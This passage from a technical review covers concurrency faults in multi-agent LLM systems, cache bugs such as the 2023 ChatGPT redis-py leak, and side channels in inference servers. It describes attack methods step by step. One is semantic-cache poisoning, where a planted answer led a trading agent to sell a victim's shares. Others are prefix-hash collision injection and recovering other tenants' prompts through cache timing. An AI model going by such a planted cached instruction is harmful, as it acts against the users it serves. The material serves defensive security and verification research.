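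Reducers also don't stop a node from using old data. In another of Khan's tests, one node edits a text while a parallel node summarizes it. The summary describes the old text, even if both updates survive. Khan presents appending as a cure for this in one part of the paper, but elsewhere more accurately calls it a change of contract rather than prevention.

Files and databases are outside LangGraph's state. A reply in the forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* advises developers to use the outside system's own transactions, or to accept a write only if the agent has read the object since the object last changed. The developer who started the thread ran five Claude Code agents on one repository and reports that about 24% of the intended changes disappeared while the build still passed. The developer is building a tool to prevent such losses, so the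 figure should be treated with some caution.

### Khan's model and its four anomalies

Khan divides each agent operation into three phases:

1. In the read phase, the operation records the values it reads and the tools available.
2. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tool to use.
3. In the write phase, all the operation's changes to the shared store take effect at once.

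Let rᵢ be the time when operation i reads and wᵢ the time when it writes. Stale generation occurs if another agent's operation j writes to something i has read, and

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ and the value i read ≠ the value j wrote.

The flight agent's booking for the old date is an example. Giving the agent a consistent snapshot at the start wouldn't help, because the snapshot can go out of date while the model is working.

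If an operation has no stale generation, everything it read is still current when it writes. We could move the read and the model call to the moment of the write without changing the result, so all three phases count as one atomic step. This condition is stricter than serializability. Khan's definition counts the flight example as an anomaly, even though the outcome is the same as if the agent had booked before the user moved the trip.

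The other three anomalies involve tools and cancelled work:

- A phantom tool is one that disappears between the read and the write. An agent decides to use a refund tool, and an administrator removes it while the model is drafting the request.
- A causal cascade leaves an operation in force after the system has cancelled another that it relied on. An agent books a hotel to fit a travel plan, a supervisor withdraws the plan, and the booking remains.
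- Tool-effect reordering occurs when an operation requests several changes in one order and they take effect in another.

### Reordered effects in ToolNode

Khan demonstrated the last of these with ToolNode, the LangGraph component that runs the tool calls in a model's answer. ToolNode starts all the calls at once, so their effects happen in whatever order the tools finish.

The test task was to create a database, update its structure, load its data, build a search index and then open it to live traffic. The prompt included no request for parallel calls. GPT-4o-mini put several calls into one answer in all 30 runs, and the effects happened out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 combined calls in 3 of 30 runs, with 2 reorderings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one tool call at a time. In some runs, the system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

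The tools and their delays were simulated, so these rates don't predict how often a real deployment would fail. No reordering occurred when the delays were equal. The mechanism is real, however, and hard to notice because the transcript looked correct even when the effects had happened in the wrong order. In all 33 answers with several calls, ToolNode returned the results in the order the model had requested.

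As with other parallel tool calls, the fault is in how the scaffold carries out the model's answer, not in the model call. Khan replaced ToolNode's parallel execution with a version that runs the tools one at a time, and the reordering disappeared in all 33 cases.

If the model can return anything, this repair guarantees only that effects happen in the order the model requested them. The model could still request live traffic before it requests the database. We can prove that traffic never reaches a missing database only if the tool that opens traffic checks that the database exists.

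### What the verifier checked

Khan's main proofs use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus proved 274 separate statements, called proof obligations. This number measures how much Verus checked, not how strong the results are.

The proofs cover programs that detect the four anomalies in recorded runs, and several runtimes that prevent them:

| Runtime | What it prevents | What Verus checked | How Khan tested it |
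|---|---|---|---|
| Locking | Stale generation | A model, and that the Rust runtime's steps match it | Live agents |
| Snapshot isolation | Stale generation | A model, and that the Rust runtime's steps match it | Live agents |
| Causal tracking | Stale generation and cascades | A model and an executable version | Simulated runs and replayed sessions with real models |
| Ordered effects | Reordering | A model and an executable version | Simulated delays |
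| Tool snapshots | Phantom tools | A model and an executable version | Simulated tool changes |

Snapshot isolation comes in two versions. The default version doesn't check operations that write nothing, so its guarantee holds only if every operation writes something. The serializable version checks every operation, so it doesn't need that condition.

For the last three runtimes, the tests used separate programs written to the same designs as the verified ones. In the simulated tests, each anomaly occurred in all 1,000 runs without protection and in none with it. Khan also tested causal tracking in 600 sessions with three real models, in which supervisors withdrew 120 plans. The unprotected system left work based on the withdrawn plan in all 120 cases, and causal tracking removed it every time.

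The proofs still depend on Verus and its standard library, two assumptions about how the models encode text as numbers, and three unproved statements about Rust's thread locks. The proofs about the locking and snapshot runtimes cover one operation at a time, so they rely on those thread locks to keep real threads from interfering within a step. The LangGraph theorem is about Khan's model of LangGraph's update rule, not LangGraph's Python code.

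### The pilot

Khan ran GPT-4o agents 100 times on each of three workloads without protection:

| Workload | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|
| A planner writes a plan, then an executor carries it out | 1% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer handle a ticket | 35% |
| An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes | 100% |

Khan designed the planning task to avoid conflicts and the editing task to guarantee them, so neither rate estimates what happens in practice. Khan's other results depended mostly on the application's design. The detector found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, but few of those runs had the necessary pattern of shared reads and writes. In six scenarios based on public examples, stale generation appeared in 90 of the 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one.

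In a repeat of the pilot, locking reduced stale generation to zero on all three workloads. Default snapshot isolation left it in 3% of the ticket sessions. In those sessions, the triager read an old ticket and passed on a conclusion without writing to the store, so the runtime never checked its read.

Locking raised the cost of the ticket workload to about 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little to the other two workloads. In the editing task, both runtimes kept stale reviews out of the store only by discarding every review.

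Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on the planning workload in a smaller study. There, Khan made 5% of commits fail at random instead of waiting for real conflicts, so the figure depends on that choice. A separate test with GPT-4o-mini counted the tokens spent on repeating rejected work:

extra tokens ≈ 108% × share of attempts rejected.

The agents use about 11% more tokens if the runtime rejects one attempt in ten, and about 54% more if it rejects half. This formula is more useful for planning than the 8% figure because developers can measure their own rejection rate.

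### Deterministic answers and arbitrary ones

Khan assumes that a model always gives the same answer when it receives the same values and tools, but the proofs about the runtimes don't use this assumption. They show that an operation's inputs are still current when it commits, whatever values it writes, so they also hold for a model that can give any answer.

Whether we assume the model is deterministic matters only for the claim that a stale value changed its answer. If the model is deterministic, we can rerun it with the new value and see whether the answer differs. If it can return any answer to any input, either value could have led to the same answer, so we can't tell from one recorded run what the stale value changed.

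Khan estimated the effect of stale generation by giving agents the old and new values and comparing their decisions. The reviewer's assessment changed in all 43 cases, and the engineer's solution changed in 18 of 33. The editor's text didn't change meaningfully in any of 100 cases, because its task didn't depend on what it had read. The detector therefore finds stale generation correctly, but its count overstates how often stale generation does harm.

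Khan defends the assumption by pointing to workflow engines such as Temporal, which record a run and replay it deterministically after a crash. Replaying a recorded answer makes the second run match the first, but we can't learn from it what the model would have answered if it had read something else.

### S-Bus: finding out what an agent read

These runtimes need a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), published a month earlier, collects it automatically. S-Bus sits between the agents and a store of shared texts, called shards. Agents request shards over HTTP, and S-Bus logs which version each agent received. It accepts an agent's write only if every shard in that agent's log is still at the logged version.

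In the paper's example, agent B writes a database migration script based on a shared description of the database:

| Event | Current version of the description | What S-Bus does |
|---|---|---|
| B reads the description | 3, for PostgreSQL | Logs that B has version 3 |
| Agent A changes the database type | 4, for SQLite | Accepts the change |
| B submits its script | 4, for SQLite | Rejects the script |

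B has to reread the description and write a new script. This is optimistic control, but B's code doesn't have to declare what it read.

The log is incomplete, because an agent can use information already in its context without requesting it again. Only 26.1% of the references in a single step matched a request in that step. A log kept for the whole session covered 99.8% of the shards agents said they had used. However, agents also named many shards they hadn't used, and Khan puts the real coverage below 70%. S-Bus can't detect when information missing from its log has gone out of date.

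The formal results cover what the log records. TLC, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, checked 20,763,484 states with three agents and found no violation. It also found none in the 2,811,301 states of a smaller version with four agents. A separate proof covers any number of agents but relies on one unproved assumption about data types. None of these results proves that the Rust program matches the model.

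Khan tested the S-Bus program itself and found no structural corruptions in 884,110 commits. A structural corruption occurs when two agents read the same version of a shard and both save changes based on it, without the later one rereading it. The established databases PostgreSQL and Redis also had none in the comparison tests, so S-Bus was as safe as they were by this measure, and its main advantage is convenience.

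The zero doesn't measure whether the saved text makes sense. An agent can read the latest version and still add a sentence that contradicts it. When several agents wrote to one shard, a language model judge found contradictions in 100% of the results with S-Bus's checks and in 85.6% without them. The checks can increase contradictions because they preserve more of what the agents write. In another test, all 40 contributions survived in each trial with the checks, but only 10 without them.

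S-Bus is meant for agents that each write to their own shard and only read the shared ones. In 600 trials of that arrangement, preventing stale reads made no measurable difference to coherence, because the judge rated every result coherent whether the agents had read current or stale text.

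## Caches that give one request another request's data

The agents in the earlier cases shared data openly, through a file, a cluster or a memory store. Online services also share state between requests automatically, because reusing work saves time and money. When this reuse goes wrong, a call can return someone else's data, even if only one agent is running.

### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

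On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source Python library for connecting to Redis, a fast data store. OpenAI cached user records in Redis to avoid querying the main database for every request.

The server kept a pool of open connections to Redis. A task borrowed a connection, used it and put it back. Each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for replies, and the library matched replies to requests only by their order. This works if every task that sends a request also collects the reply. The bug appeared when the server cancelled a task between those two steps:

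| Step | Request queue | Reply queue |
|---|---|---|
| A's task borrows the connection and asks for A's record | A | – |
| The server cancels A's task, and the connection goes back to the pool | A | – |
| Redis answers A's request | – | A's record |
| B's task borrows the connection and asks for B's record | B | A's record |
| B's task takes the first reply | B | – |
| Redis answers B's request | – | B's record |

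B's task now has A's record, and the next task to borrow the connection will get B's. *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the replies as off by one.

Most of these mix-ups caused a server error. But sometimes the reply had the type the task expected, so the server accepted another user's record as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which gave each connection a small chance of returning bad data.

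Some users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details reached anyone else, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during that window.

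OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that each record from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The first fixed releases covered only pipeline operations, which send several commands together, so NVD refers readers to a second entry for the general problem. OpenAI's check is more robust because it catches a wrong record whatever caused the mix-up.

The shared object here was a cache of user data, not the language model, so the same bug could have leaked records from an online shop. The code assumed that both queues of a pooled connection were empty. Every task had to leave them empty when it returned the connection, even if it stopped halfway. Redis and the library together were also not linearizable, because B's request received A's record although B's entry never contained it.

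### How a prefix cache recognizes text

A prefix cache reuses data inside the inference server, so a mistake there affects the model call itself. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how this works in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks with a fixed number of tokens and gives each full block an identifier:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, tokens in block i, extra values).

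A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed size. Each identifier is computed from the previous one, so hᵢ represents all the text up to the end of block i. The extra values distinguish requests that have the same tokens but must not share data. For example, two prompts with different images contain the same placeholder tokens, so vLLM adds a hash of each image.

If blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt begins with the same ten tokens as an earlier one, the new request reuses the first two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the rest.

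In principle, prefix caching can't change the answer, because a token's keys and values don't depend on any later text. vLLM therefore says that it "won't change model outputs". This assumes that equal identifiers always mean equal text and that the computer's arithmetic gives the same result each time, but neither assumption is always true.

### Predictable hashes in vLLM

There are more possible texts than hash values, so some different texts must have the same hash, which is called a collision. If a prompt's block collides with a cached one, the engine uses keys and values computed from different text. Each later identifier depends on the earlier ones, so any following blocks with the same tokens will wrongly match too.

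vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, starting each chain from the hash of `None`. From Python 3.12 onwards, that hash is a known constant. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains the danger. An attacker who knew a prompt that others were using could look for a colliding prompt in advance and send it first. The next person to use the original prompt might then get an answer based partly on the attacker's text. The scaffold's log would still show the correct prompt.

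According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw. vLLM now starts the chain from a value that changes each time the program runs, so attackers can't easily predict collisions. The developers acknowledged that a stronger hash function such as SHA-256 would be safer, but it would have been slower and used more memory. vLLM made SHA-256 the default in version 0.11.

OSV gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10. The attack is difficult, and the score assumes a small effect on the integrity of answers and none on confidentiality. With 50,000 cached messages and an average prompt length of 300, the advisory estimates one accidental collision per trillion requests. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would see one about every 270 years.

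vLLM is more cautious about confidentiality, and warns that collisions under a weaker hash function could leak private information between customers. The score fits an attacker who inserts text into someone else's request, but a collision could also work the other way and give the attacker's request data computed from a victim's prompt.

A safer cache checks more than the hash. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference engine that uses hashes only to find candidate blocks, then compares the exact tokens, the position and the preceding block. A machine-checked proof shows that every reusable entry equals what the model would compute from the same text without a cache, so a hash collision can't make the engine reuse the wrong block.

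Some other systems reuse a passage's key-value data wherever the passage appears in a prompt. The stored data can then be wrong even without a collision, because they also reflect whatever came before the passage in the first user's prompt. *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack that uses this to carry one user's context into another's request. The attack is most practical for moderately shared content, such as code files or agent skill files. It works only if the planted entry is still in the cache when the victim's request arrives.

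### Semantic caches and wrong answers

A semantic cache doesn't need the text to match at all. It stores complete answers and returns an old one when a new prompt seems to mean the same thing. An embedding model turns each prompt p into a list of numbers e(p), and two prompts match if

similarity(e(p₁), e(p₂)) ≥ τ,

where the operator chooses the threshold τ. A match saves the entire model call.

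Similar prompts can have different correct answers. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on synthetic prompts that never repeated. No answer should have been reusable, so every match GPTCache found was wrong.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested whether caches could keep wrong answers below a set share of all queries. They used five query streams and limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A fixed threshold of 0.97 exceeded the limit in 6 of the 15 combinations, once by a factor of ten. Their system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15.

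Surplus sends a random share φ of the queries it could answer from the cache to the model instead. If A of these checks reveal a wrong cached answer, the estimated number of wrong answers that users have already received is

A × (1 − φ)/φ.

With φ = 5% and three wrong answers found, the estimate is 57. The estimate is correct on average, whatever order the queries arrive in, and Surplus becomes stricter when the total grows too fast. But this limits only the average error, so it doesn't protect a user whom an attacker targets.

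Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, show how such an attack works. A secure hash changes completely when the text changes slightly, so small edits don't bring an attacker closer to a collision. A semantic cache needs similar prompts to have similar keys, so an attacker can approach a match gradually:

1. The attacker chooses a question that the victim is likely to ask.
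2. A program searches for extra words that bring the attacker's malicious prompt close to that question in the embedding model.
3. The attacker sends the prompt, and the cache stores the model's answer.
4. The victim asks the question and receives the attacker's answer.

In tests with 50 ordinary questions, the stronger version of the attack produced a match 86.9% of the time with GPTCache, 80.6% with semantic caching on AWS Bedrock, and 88.3% on Azure API Management. In a demonstration with a trading agent, the victim asked about market news, and the agent retrieved a planted answer that contained an order to sell 5,000 shares. It then placed the order from the victim's account.

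Adding a secret string to each prompt before computing its key lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving every user a separate cache stops attacks between users but leaves fewer answers to reuse. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in *LaCache*. When a prompt matches, a small model generates the first 20 or so tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. This reduced successful attacks to nearly zero and kept over 90% of legitimate matches. The paper's guarantee assumes that a malicious answer differs substantially from the right one and that the difference appears early, so an answer with a normal opening and one wrong account number might still pass.

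### Rounding that depends on other users

One user's traffic can change another's answer even without a cache. Inference servers process requests in batches because graphics processors (GPUs) work more efficiently that way. With exact arithmetic, the requests in a batch wouldn't affect one another, but rounding can make one request's result depend on the others.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100. If we start from 100 and add 0.4 five times, we still have 100. If we add the five small numbers first, we get 2, and the total is 102. Suppose this total is the score of one possible next token, and another token scores 101. The order of addition then determines which token has the higher score.

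Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of the variation to batch size. GPU programs, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A model's calculations usually give identical results when the server repeats exactly the same batch. This means most of the variation doesn't come from GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation.

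The researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of the 1,000 runs and in "New York City" in the other 8.

For an agent, a small change like this can lead to a different action. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report in *BlockLock* that changes to the batch altered the generated function call for two of 188 function-calling queries, or about 1%. An agent that makes hundreds of calls could well run into the problem.

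Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same for each request, whatever the batch size. They made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but they are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with vLLM's default kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed reproducible output could slow the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes generating the answer quickly, checking it, and redoing the parts that differ from the reproducible result.

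*CoRun* (2026) pads its calculations to fixed shapes so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. BlockLock also fixes the shape, but lets requests share more of the work. It took less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it guarantees identical results only for a fixed batch size and setup.

Qin and colleagues tested whether existing engines keep a request's scores identical, down to the last bit, when the batch changes or the engine reuses a cached prefix. This table shows how many comparisons matched exactly:

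| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B: batch changes (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B: prefix reuse (of 14) | Gemma 3 4B: batch changes (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B: prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 3 | 70 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 296 | 14 | 242 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 4 | 81 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 296 | 13 | 256 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 14 | 296 | 14 |

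Even correct reuse of a prefix can therefore change the scores slightly, but often not enough to change the chosen token. The special modes help, but how well they work depends on the model. Vosti's proof covers both kinds of variation on a single GPU. It doesn't show that the answers are right, because, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

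### Which proofs survive a wrong answer

What these faults do to a proof depends on what it claims:

| Fault | "The agent reads files only in its workspace" | "The answer depends only on the prompt and the model's own sampling" | "No customer's data reaches another customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash collision in a prefix cache | Still holds | Fails | May fail |
| Wrong match in a semantic cache | Still holds if the scaffold checks cached answers | Fails | May fail |
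| Rounding that varies with batch size | Still holds | Fails | Holds unless the amount of traffic is secret |

The first claim still holds because it allows a call to return any value, including an answer meant for another request. The proof can also ignore the cache's contents, because it already allows later calls to return anything, even if earlier calls change what they return.

The scaffold's checks must still run after the cache lookup. If the cache supplies only the model's answer, the scaffold can reject a stored request to read a forbidden file. Some caches also store an agent's tool calls and their results, and skip both the model and the tool when a prompt matches. A cached result such as "no booking exists" may be out of date or refer to another customer. A proof that assumes the tool's result is correct would then be wrong, even if it assumes nothing about the model's answer.

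Claims of the second kind are common in testing. A developer may rerun a prompt at temperature zero to reproduce a bug, or change one input and attribute any difference in the answer to that change. Khan's tests of whether a stale value mattered use the latter method, so rounding could account for some differences unless the researcher also repeats the original prompt. *Language-Based Agent Control* treats the model as a fixed function, which has the same weakness.

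The earlier results on strong linearizability treat sampling as the agent's own random choice. But if other users' traffic can change the scores, it can also change which token a given random number selects, so a failure rate measured on a quiet server may not apply exactly to a busy one.

A proof that allows every possible answer may not be enough for secrecy, because it can miss a link between the answer and a secret, as in the earlier example with a secret bit. With a faulty cache, that secret may come from another customer's prompt.

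Proving secrecy requires tracking where each value came from. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) do this for requests in the same batch in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. Their tool analyses a model's network of operations and can prove that one user's input never affects another's output. They found more than 200 public models that fail this test because of dynamic quantization, which stores numbers less precisely, on a scale computed from the data. If the scale is based on the whole batch, one user's values can change how the model rounds another's. The proof covers only outputs, so it doesn't rule out learning something from how long an answer takes.

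## Cache timing: what one tenant can learn about another

A prefix cache that always returns the right data can still leak information between tenants who share it, because one tenant's waiting time depends on what the others have sent. A scaffold's log of every prompt and answer would not show the leak.

### Why a cached prefix shortens the wait

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer. Engineers call this wait the time to first token. Roughly,

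time to first token ≈ queueing time + fixed cost + c × (L − m),

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, m is the number of tokens at its start that are already in the cache, and c is the time needed to process one token.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on two unrelated systems:

| System | Shared prefix | First token without the cache | First token with the cache |
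|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 GPU | 2,119 tokens | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms |
| vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 GPU | 1,447 tokens | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms |
| llama.cpp on an Apple M4 | 781 tokens | 1,861 ms | 173 ms |

The two systems share no code, so the effect comes from prefix caching itself, not from a quirk of one engine. On the A100, each cached token saves about 0.05 milliseconds, so a match of 2,000 tokens is easy to notice, but one more matching token makes almost no difference.

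Suppose a clinic and a stranger use the same service, and the stranger sends a prompt that begins with the same text as one of the clinic's. If the tenants share a cache, a fast answer means that somebody recently sent that text. This hardly matters for a popular set of instructions, but it does if the text is a medical form with a patient's name filled in. If each tenant has a separate cache, a fast answer reflects only the stranger's own earlier requests.

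### An audit of 17 providers

Outsiders can test whether a provider has a cache, though they usually can't inspect it. Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), using accounts they controlled and meaningless prompts. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which made 5,000 tokens. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is less than 10⁻²⁵.

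The researchers compared two procedures:

- In the miss procedure, they sent a new random prompt and measured the time to first token.
- In the hit procedure, one account sent a random prompt up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time for that request.

They collected 250 times from each procedure in random order. If the provider has no cache, or doesn't share it between the two accounts, both sets of times come from the same distribution. To check this, they used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_hit(t) and F_miss(t) be the shares of the measured times that are at most t. The test finds the largest gap,

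D = max over t of (F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)).

With 250 samples of each kind, the probability of a gap of at least D by chance is about exp(−250 D²). The researchers required a probability below 10⁻⁸, and divided that threshold further when they ran several tests on one service. A gap of about 0.28 met the threshold. False alarms were extremely unlikely, but the test could still miss a cache with a small effect.

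They first ran a simpler test, in which one account repeated an identical prompt. If they detected caching, they tested prompts with different endings, then two users in the same organization, and finally users in different organizations. They skipped that stage for services that had no organizations. A test with all 25 repetitions cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

The tests took place in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache across all users:

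| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| All users | Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; an OpenAI embedding model at both OpenAI and Azure |
| One organization | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |

OpenAI's chat model didn't share its cache between organizations, which matched its documentation. Only its embedding model did. The figure of 8 providers is a minimum, because DeepSeek also had a cache that the timing test didn't detect. DeepSeek's responses included the number of cached tokens, which let the researchers confirm that its cache wasn't shared between users.

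That kind of report would reveal a shared cache without any timing measurements, and the model's output might too. When OpenAI's embedding model responded unusually fast to a repeated prompt, each number it returned differed from its usual value by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. Gu and colleagues suspect that the cache stored its data at lower precision. To hide a shared cache, a provider would therefore have to remove these signs as well as make every response take the same time.

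The audit shows that the leak existed, but it doesn't show that anyone could read other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to find a practical way to recover text and failed, partly because they couldn't reliably tell when one more token was cached.

### Where providers draw the boundary now

The 2024 results no longer describe current services. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or documenting their policies, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

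Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, summarize more recent policies:

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organization |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace, a smaller unit than the organization-wide boundary it used before |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project |
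| vLLM | Everyone, unless the operator turns on isolation |

These boundaries prevent strangers from sharing a cache, but colleagues can still share one, so an employee might learn whether an executive in the same organization has recently sent a particular document. The boundaries separate customers only if each has its own account with the provider. Many companies instead buy access through a gateway, which may forward all its customers' requests under one account. *KeyPooling*, a study listed in Promptfoo's database of AI vulnerabilities, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway setups that deliberately pooled their access. The provider enforced its boundary correctly in these setups, but all the gateway's customers were inside it.

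### How much of a prompt can leak

Other researchers have recovered whole prompts, under more favorable conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their own server with one GPU. The server ran SGLang, an inference engine that can match prefixes one token at a time. The researchers tested an outsider with three levels of knowledge, and counted how many prompts the outsider recovered in full:

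| Type of prompt | Nothing known, whole prompt recovered | Template known, user's input recovered | User's input known, template recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with blanks (180) | 56 | 170 | 102 |
| Role descriptions (153) | 120 | 151 | 150 |
| Short instructions (1,000) | 899 | 997 | 995 |

The paper's headline success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% include partial recoveries, so they are higher than some of these counts. The middle column is the most worrying because many users of an application share the same template, and the blanks contain each user's private details. In one example, the outsider recovered a person's gender, age, weight and height.

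Wu and colleagues used the order in which the server handled requests, although later papers often describe this as an attack on the time to first token. SGLang can serve the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first, so the order shows which request matched more of the cache. This helps explain why they succeeded where the Stanford team failed. One extra matching token saves far too little time to measure over the internet, but it can still change which request goes first.

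The setup also favored the outsider in other ways. The counts above come from tests with only one other user, and the outsider could send thousands of requests. In a separate test with up to 1,000 simulated users, the recovered text became shorter once there were more than 200, because the cache filled up and discarded prompts sooner. None of the tests used a public cloud service, where two similar requests may go to different machines.

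Matching prompts in larger blocks, as vLLM does, protects ordinary prose better than forms. With blocks of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, Addagada counts about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But if an attacker knows everything in a block except an eight-digit account number, only 10⁸ possibilities remain. If the attacker already has a particular number in mind, larger blocks don't make it any harder to check whether that number is in the cache.

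### Busy servers hide part of the signal

Most of these studies used quiet servers. On a busy server, a request may wait in the queue for longer than a cache hit saves. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measures this on a vLLM server that was also handling real users' requests.

The study reports the signal as Cohen's d, the difference between the average miss and hit times divided by their typical spread. Adding artificial traffic changed it as follows:

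| Extra programs sending requests | Cohen's d | Pairs in which the cached request was faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 59% |

Most of the loss came with the first two programs, and the later decreases were too small to distinguish from chance. On a setup with two GPUs, d fell from 3.42 to 0.51.

More artificial traffic didn't always do more to hide the timing difference between cached and uncached requests. In another series of 120 runs, Abu Bakar compared randomly chosen requests of each kind. The cached one was faster 65% of the time with no artificial traffic, 53% when that traffic overlapped about 61% of the measuring time, and 57% when it was almost continuous. Irregular traffic appeared to interfere more than steady traffic, though this is only a correlation. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

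These results are consistent with the Stanford audit, which found clear differences on commercial services. The audit used 5,000-token prompts, while Abu Bakar's main server accepted at most 4,096 tokens, and longer prefixes produce a stronger signal. Pennas and colleagues also found larger gaps with bigger models and slower GPUs. Abu Bakar doesn't claim that traffic is a defence. The signal remained slightly better than chance in that series, and an outsider could wait for a quieter hour or combine many measurements.

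### Noninterference

A proof that treats the model call as one step with an arbitrary return value can't reveal this leak. The proof doesn't represent time, so it doesn't distinguish a run in which the answer takes 33 milliseconds from one in which it takes 150. Adding time wouldn't be enough, because secrecy is not a trace property, which means it can't be checked by looking at each run separately. A 33-millisecond answer is a leak only if it would have taken longer had another tenant sent something else.

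The usual definition of secrecy therefore compares pairs of runs. Let p be tenant B's own requests and s the requests of the other tenants. Let O(p, s) be the set of everything that B might observe. The system satisfies noninterference if

O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂.

In other words, changing the other tenants' requests makes no difference to what B can observe.

We might try to repair the model by including the delay and allowing it to have any value, just as we did with the answer:

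```
delay = any_duration()
reply to B after delay
```

This program satisfies noninterference, because every delay is possible whatever the other tenants sent. But a real server chooses its delays in a particular way. With the times from the A100, ignoring small variations, we get:

| | Another tenant's prompt matches | No prompt matches |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the program allows | Any | Any |
| Delays the server produces | 33 ms | 150 ms |

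The program allows both of the server's delays, so the server is a valid refinement of it. But the server violates noninterference, because B can tell the two columns apart. Computer scientists call this the refinement problem, and it arises because two equal sets can have unequal subsets. Strong linearizability doesn't solve it here, since its histories record the order of events but not how long they take.

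Real delays also vary. If a hit and a miss can each take anywhere from 20 to 200 milliseconds, the two sets of possible delays are equal even when hits are usually much faster. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires the two distributions to be the same. We can measure the leak by their total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when an observer learns nothing from the delay, to 1, when a single request is enough to distinguish the two cases with certainty.

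To prove secrecy, we therefore have to specify what causes the delay rather than allow any delay. It helps to prove that every cache entry a call reuses came from the tenant making the call. This is an ordinary trace property, so refinement preserves it, and code can enforce it. It prevents B from matching another tenant's text. It doesn't give full noninterference, because other tenants can still slow B down by keeping the server busy or evict B's entries from shared memory. B may then learn how much the others are sending, but not the content.

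### Separate caches and salted keys

The most direct way to enforce that property is to give each tenant a separate cache. Another is to add a salt, a string that differs between tenants, when computing the identifier of a prompt's first block. Each later identifier depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all. Tenants with different salts can't match each other's entries, even if their prompts are identical. vLLM added salts as an option after a public report of this timing leak.

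Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, compared several defences against three published attacks on three models. Mirage is their own system, which delays some answers:

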